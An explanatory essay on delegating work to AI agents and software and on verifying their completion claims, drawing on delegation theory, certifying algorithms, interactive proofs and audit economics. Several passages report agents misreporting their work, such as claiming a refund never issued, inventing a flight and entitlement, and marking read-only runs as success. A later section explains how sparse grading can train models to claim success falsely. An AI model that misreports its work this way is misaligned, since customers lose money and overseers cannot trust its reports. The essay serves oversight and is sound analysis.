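# Delegating to automated functions while staying responsible: checking that they did what they claimed

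## Authority, responsibility and the claim that a task is done

Delegation means that one party, the delegator, hands a task to another, the delegate, to carry out on the delegator's behalf. Many delegates are now software, such as a script that runs every night, a refund function in a booking system, or an AI agent. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that reads a request, picks its own steps and calls other software to take them. It usually finishes with a message that the work is done, called a completion claim. The delegator is still responsible for the work if that claim is false.

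In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes a customer who asks an airline for a refund. The airline's agent replies that it has updated the reservation and returned $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database holds no such refund. Advani made up this case as an illustration, then found about two thousand real instances of the pattern in the records of agents working through simulated tasks. The pattern is called false success, meaning that the agent claims to have completed a task but the final state of the system contradicts the claim. In an honest failure, the agent admits that it could not do the task or passes the customer to a person.

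When an automated function reports that it failed, everyone can see the problem, but a false report of success closes the case. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reprints a simulated airline's policy that allows 5 to 7 business days for a refund to arrive, so for a week or more, a refund that nobody issued looks the same as one on its way.

### What the airline gave away and what it kept

The simulated airline gave its agent some authority, which is permission to act and to use given resources on another's behalf. That authority is narrow. After a cancelled flight, the agent may offer a certificate worth $100 per passenger, but only if the customer complains, explicitly asks for compensation, and has silver or gold status, holds travel insurance or flies business class. The software behind the agent may well be able to issue a certificate of any size to anyone. Bucci and Lu call that capability and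 insist on distinguishing it from authority in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They hold that an automated system cannot create its own authority and can only exercise what a principal, the person or organisation at the top for whom the work is done, has granted. The grant, in their view, should cover no more than the purpose needs.

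Responsibility is the duty to see that the task is done properly. The airline assigned the refund to the agent but kept its duty to see that customers get their money. It also kept accountability, which means having to explain the outcome and accept its consequences. An agent can generate an explanation of what went wrong, though it may not be accurate. Accepting consequences is harder for it, because it ordinarily has nothing of its own to lose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that delegates post a financial stake before they start and forfeit it if the work proves bad. That would help, though the money would presumably come from whoever runs the agent. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair harm. Here the customer would seek the $686 from the airline, subject to laws that vary from place to place.

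### The maxim and its sources

Soldiers and managers have long said that you can delegate authority but not responsibility. The US War Department's *Staff Officers' Field Manual* (1940) states that the commander alone answers to his superior for "all that his unit does or fails to do", and that he cannot shift this responsibility to his staff or to subordinate commanders. Under the Army's wartime field regulations, *FM 100-5*, a commander may take suggestions from any subordinate, but the decision remains his.

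Modern doctrine keeps the rule but uses the word "accountability". *ADP 6-0* (2019), the Army's manual on mission command, allows commanders to delegate authority but states that they "still retain overall accountability" for the actions of their commands. Under the manual, whoever receives authority also takes on the duty to complete the assigned task successfully. The manual also limits what commanders may delegate, quoting German field regulations of the 1930s under which a commander must not surrender decisions for which he alone is responsible.

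HR Daily Advisor's *Delegation* calls the maxim a common statement in management. Management writers also tend to soften it. In a passage on teams, Leading Blog (2011) says that a leader cannot delegate responsibility but can assign it. CACC's *Authority and Responsibility* (2006), a training handout for California cadets, calls the maxim "technically true" but urges leaders to build a sense of responsibility in their subordinates.

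The maxim needs this softening because, read literally, it would leave a subordinate with powers and no duties. These writers describe something closer to a loan of authority, in which the delegate takes on a responsibility of its own and the delegator stays accountable. The subcontracting rule in Tomašev and colleagues' paper is consistent with this, although their definition of delegation includes a "transfer" of accountability along with authority and responsibility. Under that rule, an agent that passes work on remains accountable for the whole task it accepted and cannot escape by blaming its subcontractor. Delegation therefore makes the delegate accountable too, without relieving those above it.

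The delegator's half of this carries over to software with little trouble, but the other half assumes a subordinate whom someone can question, retrain, demote or dismiss. Small Wars Journal's *Commandership* describes accountability as the means by which the nation and the Army enforce responsibility. An airline has no comparable way to enforce responsibility on its automated refund agent. Unlike an army officer who delegates to a subordinate, the airline can't rely on a second person who will also have to answer for the task, which is a reason for it to check more.

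### Delegation as part of someone else's plan

Computer scientists needed a more exact account, because the idea of a software agent involves acting "on behalf of" someone. Castelfranchi and Falcone supplied one in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), and their *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* set out the details a year later. In their theory, A delegates to B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in A's own plan. They write this as Delegates(A B x), where the task x is a pair (α, g) made up of an action and the state of the world it should bring about. For the refund, α is the call that issues the money and g is $686 on the customer's card. Anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action, though they may not know which.

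Their theory allows for delegation without any agreement. In weak delegation, A expects B to do something useful, prefers to get the result that way, and so doesn't do it itself. B need not know about this or even have a mind. A clerk who relies on a nightly script delegates in this sense. Strict delegation requires that B know of A's reliance, accept the task and commit itself to A. A language-model agent readily produces the words of such a commitment, but the words don't establish that it has the intention the definition requires. False success is a good reason not to depend on that intention.

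Delegation may also be closed or open. A closed task is fully specified ("call the refund function with these arguments"), while an open one states only an aim ("sort out this customer's cancellation") and leaves the method to the delegate. Delegators often have to leave a task open because they lack the local, up-to-date knowledge needed to specify it fully. This makes checking harder, since a delegator who does not know which action to expect cannot simply look for it in the log.

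Falcone and Castelfranchi treat the check as one more action that somebody has to perform. The delegator can keep it, give it to a third party, leave it to the delegate, or drop it. The choice may be stated explicitly or implied by the parties' roles. An airline that marks a case as resolved because the agent reported it resolved in its closing message has left the check to the delegate, perhaps without deciding to.

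### Kinds of delegate, and chains of them

The simplest delegate is a fixed subroutine, which runs the same instructions every time. Tomašev and colleagues mostly set subroutines aside because delegating to them, though it needs care, is far more limited in scope. A tool is a function that a person or program calls for one bounded operation, such as rebooking a flight. An agent chooses which tools to call and in what order. An orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to delegates and combines their results. A tool normally reports completion with a result or error code from the operation it has just run, but an agent writes its closing message as free text, and nothing forces that text to match what the tools returned.

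Bucci and Lu also distinguish systems that advise from systems that act. An agent that can issue a refund exercises authority, while one that only recommends the refund to a clerk influences the decision without exercising authority.

When delegates pass on parts of their work, they form a delegation chain. Suppose the airline, as principal, runs an orchestrator that gives refunds to a payments agent, which calls a refund tool. Falcone and Castelfranchi saw that if each party knows only its own part and leaves the method of the next part open, nobody may fully know the whole plan. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if A delegates to B and B to C, A may have no contract with C and no view of C's work. B therefore has to check C's work and send A an attestation, a signed statement by one party about work done by another. A then has to check both B's own contribution and whether B really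 checked C's. Liability follows the same contracts, so A holds B liable and B seeks recourse from C.

### Three questions a check may answer

"Did it work?" hides at least three questions, and a check that settles one of them can leave the others open.

*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) reports an airline test in which a customer confirmed a change to a cheaper flight and asked for the refund to go to the original payment method. The agent replied that the original method was a gift card and that $2,580 would be credited back, but it never made the call that would have changed the booking. A log of tool calls can expose this. So can a receipt, which is a signed record of a single call, produced by the system that ran the call and not by the agent. A report is an overclaim if the agent's own record shows that it did not do the work it reports.

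To check whether a function produced the stated result, one has to look at the system it acted on. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps that Advani also studied, agents often made a long series of calls that only read data, changed nothing, and then entered "success" in a status field. In the refund example, an agent that never called the refund function has both overclaimed and falsely reported success. If it made the call and the payment system rejected the call, the log would show an attempt, and only the database would show that no refund exists.

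An action recorded as complete may not be what the principal wanted. A database can contain a refund of exactly $686 that went to the wrong card. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) lists wrong refund destinations and wrong amounts among its types of agent failure. Sometimes the instructions are ambiguous. The simulated airline allows a $50 certificate per passenger when an eligible customer complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel the reservation". *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a case in which a customer complained but declined any change. In one run, GPT-5 treated the change as a precondition, so it changed the flights and then issued the expected $150. The run scored zero because the answer key specified compensation with no change. Both readings are defensible, and inspecting the database could not settle which one the airline meant.

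### Checking the outcome and checking the process

An outcome check tests the final result, while a process check tests the steps taken to reach it, and either can pass where the other fails. The GPT-5 run contained every action that the answer key required and still ended in the wrong state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports the opposite case, in runs that a benchmark had scored as successes. In what the paper calls phantom execution, the customer confirms and the agent does nothing. In another run, an agent invented a flight, made up an entitlement to a certificate and promised a cancellation that it never carried out. The benchmark compares databases, so when the correct result is an unchanged database, an agent that makes promises and does nothing still passes.

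Process checks take more work, since someone has to record and read the steps. Tomašev and colleagues consider them essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the result. A delegator can prepare either kind of check in advance by attaching a verification function to a subtask. This is a test, written as code or as instructions to a judge, that the subtask's output must pass.

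### How much checking a task needs

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties of a task that bear on how to delegate it. Four of them do most to decide how much checking it needs:

- **Verifiability** is how easily and cheaply someone can validate the outcome. A mathematical proof in formal notation ranks high, because a program can check it. Open-ended research ranks low.
- **Reversibility** is the degree to which one can undo the effects. A drafted email is reversible, and a sent one is not.
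- **Criticality** is how important the task is and how bad a failure would be. Changing a patient's prescription ranks far above tagging a support ticket.
- **Subjectivity** is the extent to which success is a matter of preference. Their example is "design a compelling logo", where the person who wants the logo has to keep looking at drafts.

The other seven are complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, and contextuality, meaning how much background, some of it sensitive, the delegate needs to do the work.

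Verifiability determines how hard a task is to check, while criticality and reversibility determine how much harm could follow from not checking it. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, certain tasks of little consequence, the overhead of contracts and verification may exceed the value of the task. The refund does not quite fit that description. The airline can verify it with a single database query, though the customer may have to wait a week to find out. A missing refund is easy to put right once someone notices, but a refund paid to a stranger's card may not be. The hard cases are high-stakes tasks that are difficult to verify, such as open-ended research that will guide medical treatment. For these, the delegator has to find a delegate that has earned a good deal of trust, or pay for slow and expensive human review.

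## Theory of checking delegated work

The airline can confirm a $686 refund with one look at its database. Many delegated tasks are harder to check. If a program reports that no flight schedule is more profitable than the one it found, the airline sees only the report, and repeating the search would defeat the purpose of delegating it. Computer scientists have studied when checking work can take much less effort than doing it. Economists have studied delegation when the delegate may have interests of its own and the delegator can't see everything it does.

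### Answers that come with a proof

People had quick ways to check arithmetic long before computers. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes "casting out nines", a test of multiplication that al-Khwarizmi gave in his book on algebra. One adds up the digits of each number, repeating until a single digit remains, and does the multiplication again with those digits. For 12 × 34 = 408, the factors reduce to 3 and 7. Their product, 21, reduces to 3, and so does 408. A claimed answer of 409 reduces to 4 and fails. A claimed answer of 480 passes, however, because the test compares only remainders after division by nine. The test never rejects a correct answer, but it misses any error that is a multiple of nine. Dividing by a prime picked at random from a large enough range, instead of by nine, makes any particular error very unlikely to pass.

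Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan built a general theory of program checking around 1990. Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function f, and a user wants to check its answer P(x) for one input x. Their checker may also run P on other inputs. If P is right on every input, the checker must accept with high probability, and if P(x) is wrong, it must reject with high probability. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. The user can therefore check one answer without showing that the program is right in general.

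Blum and Kannan mostly checked existing programs without changing them. McConnell and colleagues want the program to be a certifying algorithm, which returns its output y together with a witness w. A separate, much simpler checker accepts only if w proves that y is correct for the input x. For example, Euclid's method returns 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. An extended version also returns two whole numbers, −3 and 7, such that −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21. The checker confirms that the equation holds and that 21 divides both inputs. Any number that divides both inputs must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can exceed 21. The user needs to follow only that short argument, not how the program found −3 and 7.

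The same idea works for a simple version of the flight schedule. Let x and y be the numbers of two kinds of flight. The profit is 3x + 2y, and the limits are x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 2. A program returns x = 2 and y = 2, for a profit of 10. Its witness is a pair of multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. Multiplying the limits by these numbers and adding them gives 3x + 2y ≤ 10 for every permitted schedule, so a checker can confirm that 10 is the maximum without searching the alternatives. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that this works for linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear limits. Real schedules also require whole numbers of aircraft and crew, and then the best multipliers may prove only that the answer is close to the best.

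Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher became interested in certifying algorithms because of a bug in LEDA, their software library. LEDA included a test of whether a given network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them such a drawing of a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way. The published algorithm was correct, but the code contained a mistake that took them some days to find. The program had always supplied a layout when it answered yes, but users had no way to check a no. After the repair, it also had to justify a no by identifying one of two small patterns that rule out such a drawing.

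One limit of using certificates to check delegated work is that the proof may depend on a condition that the certificate doesn't establish. For example, a program that searches a sorted list for a booking number can prove that the number is absent by pointing to two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger. This proof holds only if the list is actually sorted, and confirming that would take longer than the search.

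A check may also cover only part of the job. It is easy to confirm that a sorting program's output is in order, but a program that discarded the customer's data and returned "1, 2, 3" would pass that check. Confirming that the output contains the same items as the input is harder. McConnell and colleagues give a neat solution, which they credit to Gerhard Goos. The program may move items only through a small, verified routine that swaps two of them. This restriction on the process prevents items from being lost, whatever else goes wrong, so the outcome check only has to cover the order.

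McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. They also proved that every deterministic program has a certifying version that is not significantly slower, but the construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which is usually missing. For some problems, they knew of no certifying algorithm as fast as the best ordinary one. The approach remains in use. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies it to programs that look for errors in other programs, where a wrong "no errors found" is a particular problem.

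### Freivalds' test

Some checks need only random numbers and no witness. The standard example is the test for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a delegate receives two matrices A and B, each a table of numbers with n rows and n columns, and returns C, claiming that C = AB. A delegator who recomputed the product by the schoolbook method would need n³ multiplications, or a billion for n = 1,000.

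Freivalds' delegator instead picks a list r of n random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications. The delegator does this three times, for Br, A(Br) and Cr, which takes about 3 million multiplications in total. The two results always agree if C is right, and they disagree at least half of the time if C is wrong.

For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the delegate returns C, which has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error because the faulty column is multiplied by zero. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), which reveals the error. Of the four possible lists r, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) catch it.

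The general proof is similar. Let D = AB − C be the table of errors. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. With the other elements of r held fixed, changing the element in position j from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two choices can make that entry zero. The delegator picks between them by a fair coin toss, so a wrong product passes a round with probability at most 1/2.

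Twenty independent rounds reduce that probability to (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. They require about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the schoolbook method. Faster matrix multiplication methods narrow the gap somewhat.

The guarantee holds whatever the cause of the error and however clever the delegate, as long as the delegator chooses r after receiving C. A delegate that knew r in advance could construct a wrong C that passes. The same timing requirement applies to spot checks in general, including an auditor's choice of which refunds to look up.

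### Questioning a delegate about a long computation

Matrix products have a convenient structure that most computations lack. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 paper, gave a method for checking a much wider class of computations. They had in mind projects such as SETI@home, in which volunteers' computers scan radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A volunteer could report that a recording contains nothing without having scanned it. The delegator cannot rescan everything, and nothing else would reveal a missed signal.

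In their method, an interactive proof, the delegator asks the delegate a series of random questions about the computation. At its core is a procedure called sum-check. Suppose a delegate has to add up the values of f(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y over every combination of x and y that are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the true total is 9, but the delegate claims 10. The exchange goes like this:

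1. The delegator asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 7x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9. To support its claim the delegate must send a false one, say 8x + 1, whose values add up to 10.
2. The delegator picks a random number, say x = 5. The false formula gives 41, where the true one gives 36. The delegate now has to defend 41 as the sum of f(5, 0) and f(5, 1).
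3. The delegator asks for f(5, y) as a formula in y. The true one is 16y + 10, and the delegate sends 21y + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41.
4. The delegator picks y = 3. The delegate's formula gives 73. The delegator works out f(5, 3) directly, gets 58, and rejects.

A false straight line can meet the true one at most once, so the delegate escapes detection only if the delegator happens to pick that point, which is very unlikely when the numbers are drawn from a large range. Adding up four values is easier than questioning the delegate, but with 40 variables there are about a trillion values to add, while the questioning takes 40 rounds.

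Goldwasser and colleagues treat a computation as layers of simple operations, with each layer taking its inputs from the one below. The delegate makes a claim about the top layer, which holds the answer. Sum-check turns this into a claim about the next layer down, and is repeated until the delegator can check the claim directly against the original input. For a computation with S operations in d layers and an input of length n, the delegate's work grows as a polynomial in S, and the delegator's as n times a polynomial in d and the logarithm of S. An honest delegate always convinces the delegator, while a dishonest one succeeds with probability at most 1/2, however much computing power it has. Repetition reduces this probability, as in Freivalds' test.

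The saving is large when d is much smaller than S, meaning many operations could run in parallel. It disappears when the computation is one long chain of steps. The theorem also requires the layers to have a short, regular description, since otherwise the delegator would spend as long reading that description as doing the work.

Later researchers built working systems on this and related proofs, including zero-knowledge proofs, which hide the delegate's data. The delegate does most of the extra work. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verde* that producing a general-purpose proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program. They cite times of more than a minute to prove one pass through a neural network with 125 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and about 15 minutes to prove one step of training.

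### Two rival workers and a referee

A delegator who can use two or more servers can get a guarantee with much less computation. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum, 2013) describes how. The delegator gives the same computation to several servers and obtains the correct answer as long as one of them is honest, whereas a majority vote would need more than half to be honest.

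Suppose two servers run the same million-step program from the same starting state and return different answers. There must be a step before which their states agreed and after which they differed. To find it, the referee, who may be the delegator, asks each server for a short fingerprint of its state at step 500,000. If the fingerprints match, the servers diverged after that step; if not, they diverged at or before it. Each comparison halves the range, so about twenty isolate a single step. The referee then carries out that step to see which server got it wrong. Neither server can later substitute a different state with the same fingerprint.

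Arun and colleagues adapted the method to training neural networks, where a single state can take up many gigabytes. Their referee first finds the training step at which two providers diverged, then the operation within that step, and redoes only that operation. If the providers record 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they rerun under 6% of the training to settle a dispute. Because two providers do the same job, the total computation is at least double that of the original program, but Arun and colleagues keep it below ten times.

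Two computers can run the same program correctly and still get different results, which the theory assumes cannot happen. Computers round decimal numbers, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. To solve this, Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes every chip add in the same order, which slowed training and inference on a Llama model with about a billion parameters by around 60%.

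*Verde* also covers the case where every provider is dishonest. The referee still exposes all but one of them and accepts a wrong answer from the last. If they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute begins. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, because two agents built on the same language model can easily misread a task in the same way without colluding or being dishonest. A referee who acts only on disagreement would miss the error. Using two agents helps to the extent that their errors are independent.

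*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the arrangement from computations to models. A learner who can't see inside a model questions two powerful, competing provers, one of whom is honest, and can judge the model's quality more accurately and with less effort than without the provers.

### Proof that the wrong task was done properly

Each of these methods can establish that a delegate carried out a specified computation on a given input, but not that the delegator specified the right one. Suppose a provider proves that the airline's chosen language model, given the customer's messages, produced the sentence "I have refunded $686 to your card." The proof would be valid even if no refund existed, because the specified computation was the production of text. To cover the refund itself, the airline has to write a specification about the payment system's records, and someone has to vouch for those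 records. A refund to the wrong card would still pass the check if the specification named that card.

Mathematical proof is less useful for an open task such as "sort out this customer's cancellation", because somebody must first turn the aim into a condition that a program can test. The proof does not cover errors in that step.

Checking work can be easier than doing it. Goldwasser and colleagues mention the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Finding such a trip may take a very long search, while checking a proposed one is quick. It is not known whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly; this is the P versus NP question. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by its AI that a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false, along with a version of the proof that a computer can check.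 The conjecture concerns how long certain of these problems must take to solve. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that such a refutation does not establish that P equals NP.

Delegators can check a lot of work without knowing the answer. Freivalds' test and the methods of Goldwasser and colleagues save work on problems that can already be solved quickly. But being able to check one claim easily doesn't mean a stronger claim is also easy to check. For example, confirming that a proposed trip visits every point is simple, but confirming that no shorter trip exists may not be.

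### Delegates with interests of their own

A mathematical proof protects the delegator whatever the delegate's motives. When no such proof is available, or it requires too many resources, the delegator has to consider the delegate's incentives. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) combines proofs with incentives. Each of its two provers tries to maximize its payoff minus the cost of computing, rather than acting out of honesty or malice. The mechanism has to work with a referee who has very little time and memory.

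In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström considered a delegator who sees a result, which depends partly on luck, but not the effort behind it. Flat pay gives the delegate no reason to make an effort. Pay that depends on the result gives it a reason, but a cautious delegate will want compensation for the risk of bad luck. Holmström found that further evidence is worth using in the contract exactly when it carries information about effort that the result does not already contain. Let x be the result, y the further evidence and a the effort. The evidence adds nothing if the probability f(x, y; a) of seeing x and y splits into g(x, y) × h(x; a), because effort then affects only the second factor, which does not involve y.

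For the refund agent, x might be whether the refund appears in the database, and y the log of the agent's calls. If the refund is missing, the log can show whether the agent never tried or the payment system rejected its call. The log is therefore useful, even though the database alone is enough to establish whether the customer has the money. A second copy of the database entry would have no value because it would add no information.

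Robert Townsend's paper of the same year, *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, supposes that the delegator can learn the truth by paying for it. In his setting, which resembles a loan, the borrower knows how much a project earned and the lender does not, but the lender can pay for an audit. The repayment has to be the same for every report that does not trigger an audit, since otherwise the borrower would always choose the report with the lowest repayment. The arrangement works roughly like debt and bankruptcy. If the borrower owes $40 and reports earnings of $40 or more, the borrower pays $40 without an audit. If the borrower reports less than $40, the lender audits and takes whatever the project earned.

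Townsend's lender pays to check only the reports that would benefit the borrower if they were false. In lending those are reports of bad news, but in delegated work they are claims of completion, because a delegate usually gains by saying that the task is done. An airline with a limited audit budget should therefore spend most of it on cases that the agent marked as resolved, and little on those where the agent reported failure. A complaints department tends to do the reverse, because the cases that reach it are those where something has visibly gone wrong. Townsend also showed that auditing at random can be cheaper than auditing every suspect report.

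Both models leave the delegator in charge of the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole questioned how much control this gives the delegator. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. In their model, the delegator and the delegate each try to find out which of several projects is good. The delegator succeeds with probability E and the delegate with probability e. An informed delegator picks the project it prefers. An uninformed delegator does best to approve whatever an informed delegate recommends, because some projects are terrible and a blind choice would be worse. The delegate therefore controls the decision with probability (1 − E) × e.

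Suppose a clerk must approve the refund agent's recommendations but has time to understand only one case in ten. If the agent forms a definite view in eight cases out of ten, it in effect decides 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of them. The clerk formally decides every case but in practice decides only 10%, and in the remaining 18% neither knows enough. Restricting a system to giving advice therefore protects less than it seems to, because an adviser whose advice nobody can judge has most of the real authority. How much harm this does depends on how often the clerk's and the agent's aims coincide, which Aghion and Tirole treat as a separate quantity.

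They also found that close supervision reduces the effort a human subordinate puts into finding good projects, because the subordinate expects to be overruled. Software has no morale, so a delegator can probably check a program more closely than a colleague without this side effect.

### When a check pays for itself

These ideas lead to a simple rule for a single claim. Let q be the chance that the claim is false, L the loss from accepting a false claim, d the chance that a check catches it, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is q × L. With one, the delegator pays c and still loses L in the cases that the check misses, for a total of c + q × (1 − d) × L. The check is worthwhile when the second total is smaller, which simplifies to

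c < q × d × L.

Suppose that 5% of the agent's refund claims are false and a check catches 90% of those. For the $686 refund, a check is worth up to 0.05 × 0.9 × $686, or about $31. A database query costs far less than that, so the airline should run one every time. Having a clerk spend ten minutes on the case, at a cost of $5, is also worthwhile unless fewer than about 1 in 120 claims are false.

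The rule is easy to misapply by counting only the delegator's own losses in L. If the refund never arrives, the customer is out $686 and the airline has kept money it owes. An airline that counted only its own losses might set L at the cost of handling a complaint and conclude that checking isn't worthwhile. Since the airline is accountable for the refund, it should count the customer's loss as well. An average is also a poor guide when nobody could recover from the loss, and a delegator may then reasonably spend more on checking than the rule allows.

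A second check is also worth much less than the first. After the claim has passed one check, the chance that it is false drops from 5% to about 0.5%, so another equally good check is worth about $3.20. This figure assumes that the two checks miss different errors, and if both rely on the same faulty record, the second is worth nothing.

Checks also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 2% of the true claims and each flag costs $20 to investigate, the $31 falls by about 40 cents. When errors are rare and the check often raises false alarms, this cost can outweigh all the other terms in the calculation.

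Finally, the delegator has to know q, and can learn it only by checking. Customers' complaints are a poor substitute because they leave out false claims that nobody notices. Checking a random sample gives a fair estimate if the delegator divides the share of claims found false by d, to allow for the false claims that the checks miss.

### How often to audit

The cost rule treats q as a fact about the delegate. A delegate that chooses whether to lie will adjust q to the checking it expects. Suppose the airline pays an outside vendor $10 for each case that the vendor's agent closes as resolved. Let g be this gain from a false claim, P the penalty if the airline finds out, a the share of claims that it audits, and d again the chance that an audit catches a false one. The airline catches a false claim with probability a × d. The vendor then forfeits the $10 and pays P. Otherwise it keeps the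 $10. Its expected profit from the false claim is

(1 − a × d) × g − a × d × P,

which is negative when a × d × (g + P) is greater than g. Misreporting therefore stops paying when

a > g / (d × (g + P)).

With g = $10, P = $90 and d = 0.8, the airline has to audit more than 12.5% of claims. The required rate depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty for a false claim | Audit rate needed (g = $10, d = 0.8) |
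|---|---|
| $0 | 125%, which is impossible |
| $10 | 62.5% |
| $90 | 12.5% |
| $990 | 1.25% |

If a vendor caught making a false claim loses only the fee, no amount of imperfect auditing makes honesty the better choice, because a false claim earns $10 when it succeeds and costs nothing when it fails. In this example, even a full audit can deter false claims only if the penalty exceeds $2.50. A large penalty lets the airline audit very little, but the vendor must have the money to pay it. A stake posted in advance, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, makes the penalty credible only up to the size of the stake.

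The cost rule and the audit rule conflict. If auditing deters all false claims, q falls to zero and audits are no longer worth their price. An airline following the cost rule would then stop auditing, and the vendor could start lying again. Without a firm commitment to audit, the two sides settle where neither gains by changing its behavior, which for the airline is where c = q × d × L. With a $5 check that catches 90% of false claims and a loss of $686, q settles at about 0.8%. Raising the penalty lets the airline audit less often but doesn't change the share of false claims, because the penalty isn't in that formula. To get q to zero, the airline has to bind itself to keep auditing even after months of finding nothing, for example by writing the audit rate into the contract.

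### Whether the delegate responds to penalties

The audit rule assumes a delegate that knows about the penalty, dislikes it and can act differently. A vendor plausibly meets all three conditions. It can read the contract and repair or replace its agent. A nightly script meets none of them, so fining it would have no effect on what it does.

A language-model agent falls somewhere in between. While its parameters stay fixed, it retains nothing from one case to the next unless someone stores a record and feeds it back, so a penalty for one false claim cannot by itself change what the agent writes later. The airline could put a warning about audits in the agent's instructions, but economic theory cannot settle whether the warning would change the agent's claims, so that has to be tested by experiment. Many false claims are also mistakes rather than decisions to deceive. An agent that has misread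 an error message as a confirmation will report success with or without a penalty, whereas a human facing a penalty might check again.

Developers can penalise a model more directly during training, which adjusts the model's parameters to raise its average score. The audit rule then applies to points instead of dollars. If graders examine too few claims, or miss too many false ones, training will favour a model that claims success whether or not it succeeded.

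The audit rate must be high enough to deter each kind of false claim, not just the average one. Suppose that 80% of false claims have no tool call behind them and graders catch 95% of those they examine, while the other 20% rest on a call that failed and graders catch only 20% of those they examine. The average value of d is still 0.8, so an audit rate of 13% looks sufficient with g = 10 and P = 90. That rate deters claims with no call behind them, but claims that rest on a failed call would still bring a net gain on average unless graders examined at least half of all cases. Training of this kind would teach the model to make the call and ignore the error. The total number of false claims might well fall, but d would fall too, because the remaining false claims would be the ones graders are worst at catching.

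The same applies to a vendor that learns what the airline looks at. An airline can therefore rely on the audit rule only if it keeps measuring d against new kinds of false claim and has evidence that the delegate responds to penalties. Without that evidence, it must use the cost rule, which for refunds means looking up every one.

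## Choosing the function for a task

Before the airline can check a refund, it has to choose what will issue the refund. It may have a script, its own payments agent and several outside services, any of which could do it. The airline is accountable for this choice as well as for the refund. Many systems now let a language model choose, in which case the airline also needs to know what influences the model's choice.

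### Ways of matching a task to a function

The simplest method is a registry, which lists the available functions. Developers add an entry for each function, describing what it can do, the inputs it needs and what it returns. The delegator writes down what the task requires, rules out functions that don't meet those requirements, and picks from the rest by price, speed or past results.

Many AI agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to other software. The model receives each tool's name, its server's name, a description, and a parameter schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts, but not the tool's code. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) analysed entries for 367,174 tools from five registries. Among the tools for sending email, 169 were named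 "send_email", and these used 78 different sets of inputs.

A model can't read through that many entries for every request, so a search program usually makes a shortlist. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method in which the program converts the request and each tool's description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then keeps the tools closest to the request. Good tools with poor descriptions tend to miss the shortlist. *From Language to Action* (2026) warns that agents may also select a tool whose description fits the task but which fails when they run it.

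Owners can advertise their agents in a similar way. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol Google announced in 2025, an agent's owner publishes an "agent card", a file that lists the agent's skills, the input and output types it handles, and how to connect to it. Another program can use the card to decide whether to send the agent a task. The card is the owner's own description of the agent. A digital signature can confirm who published it, but not that the agent can do what it lists.

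Reid Smith's Contract Net protocol, published in 1980, has the functions respond to the task instead of having the delegator look them up:

1. A program with a task to hand over, called the manager, announces it. The announcement briefly describes the task and states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. Programs that are eligible and free compare the announcement with their own abilities, and some of them send bids.
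3. The manager compares the bids and awards the task to the best one. The winner does the work and reports back. It may also split the task and announce the parts, which creates a delegation chain.

A bid can include information that a registry entry often lacks, such as how busy the bidder is right now. But a bid is also a promise, and an outside vendor that earns $10 per closed case has a reason to exaggerate. Smith's programs had no such reason because they were cooperating parts of one system.

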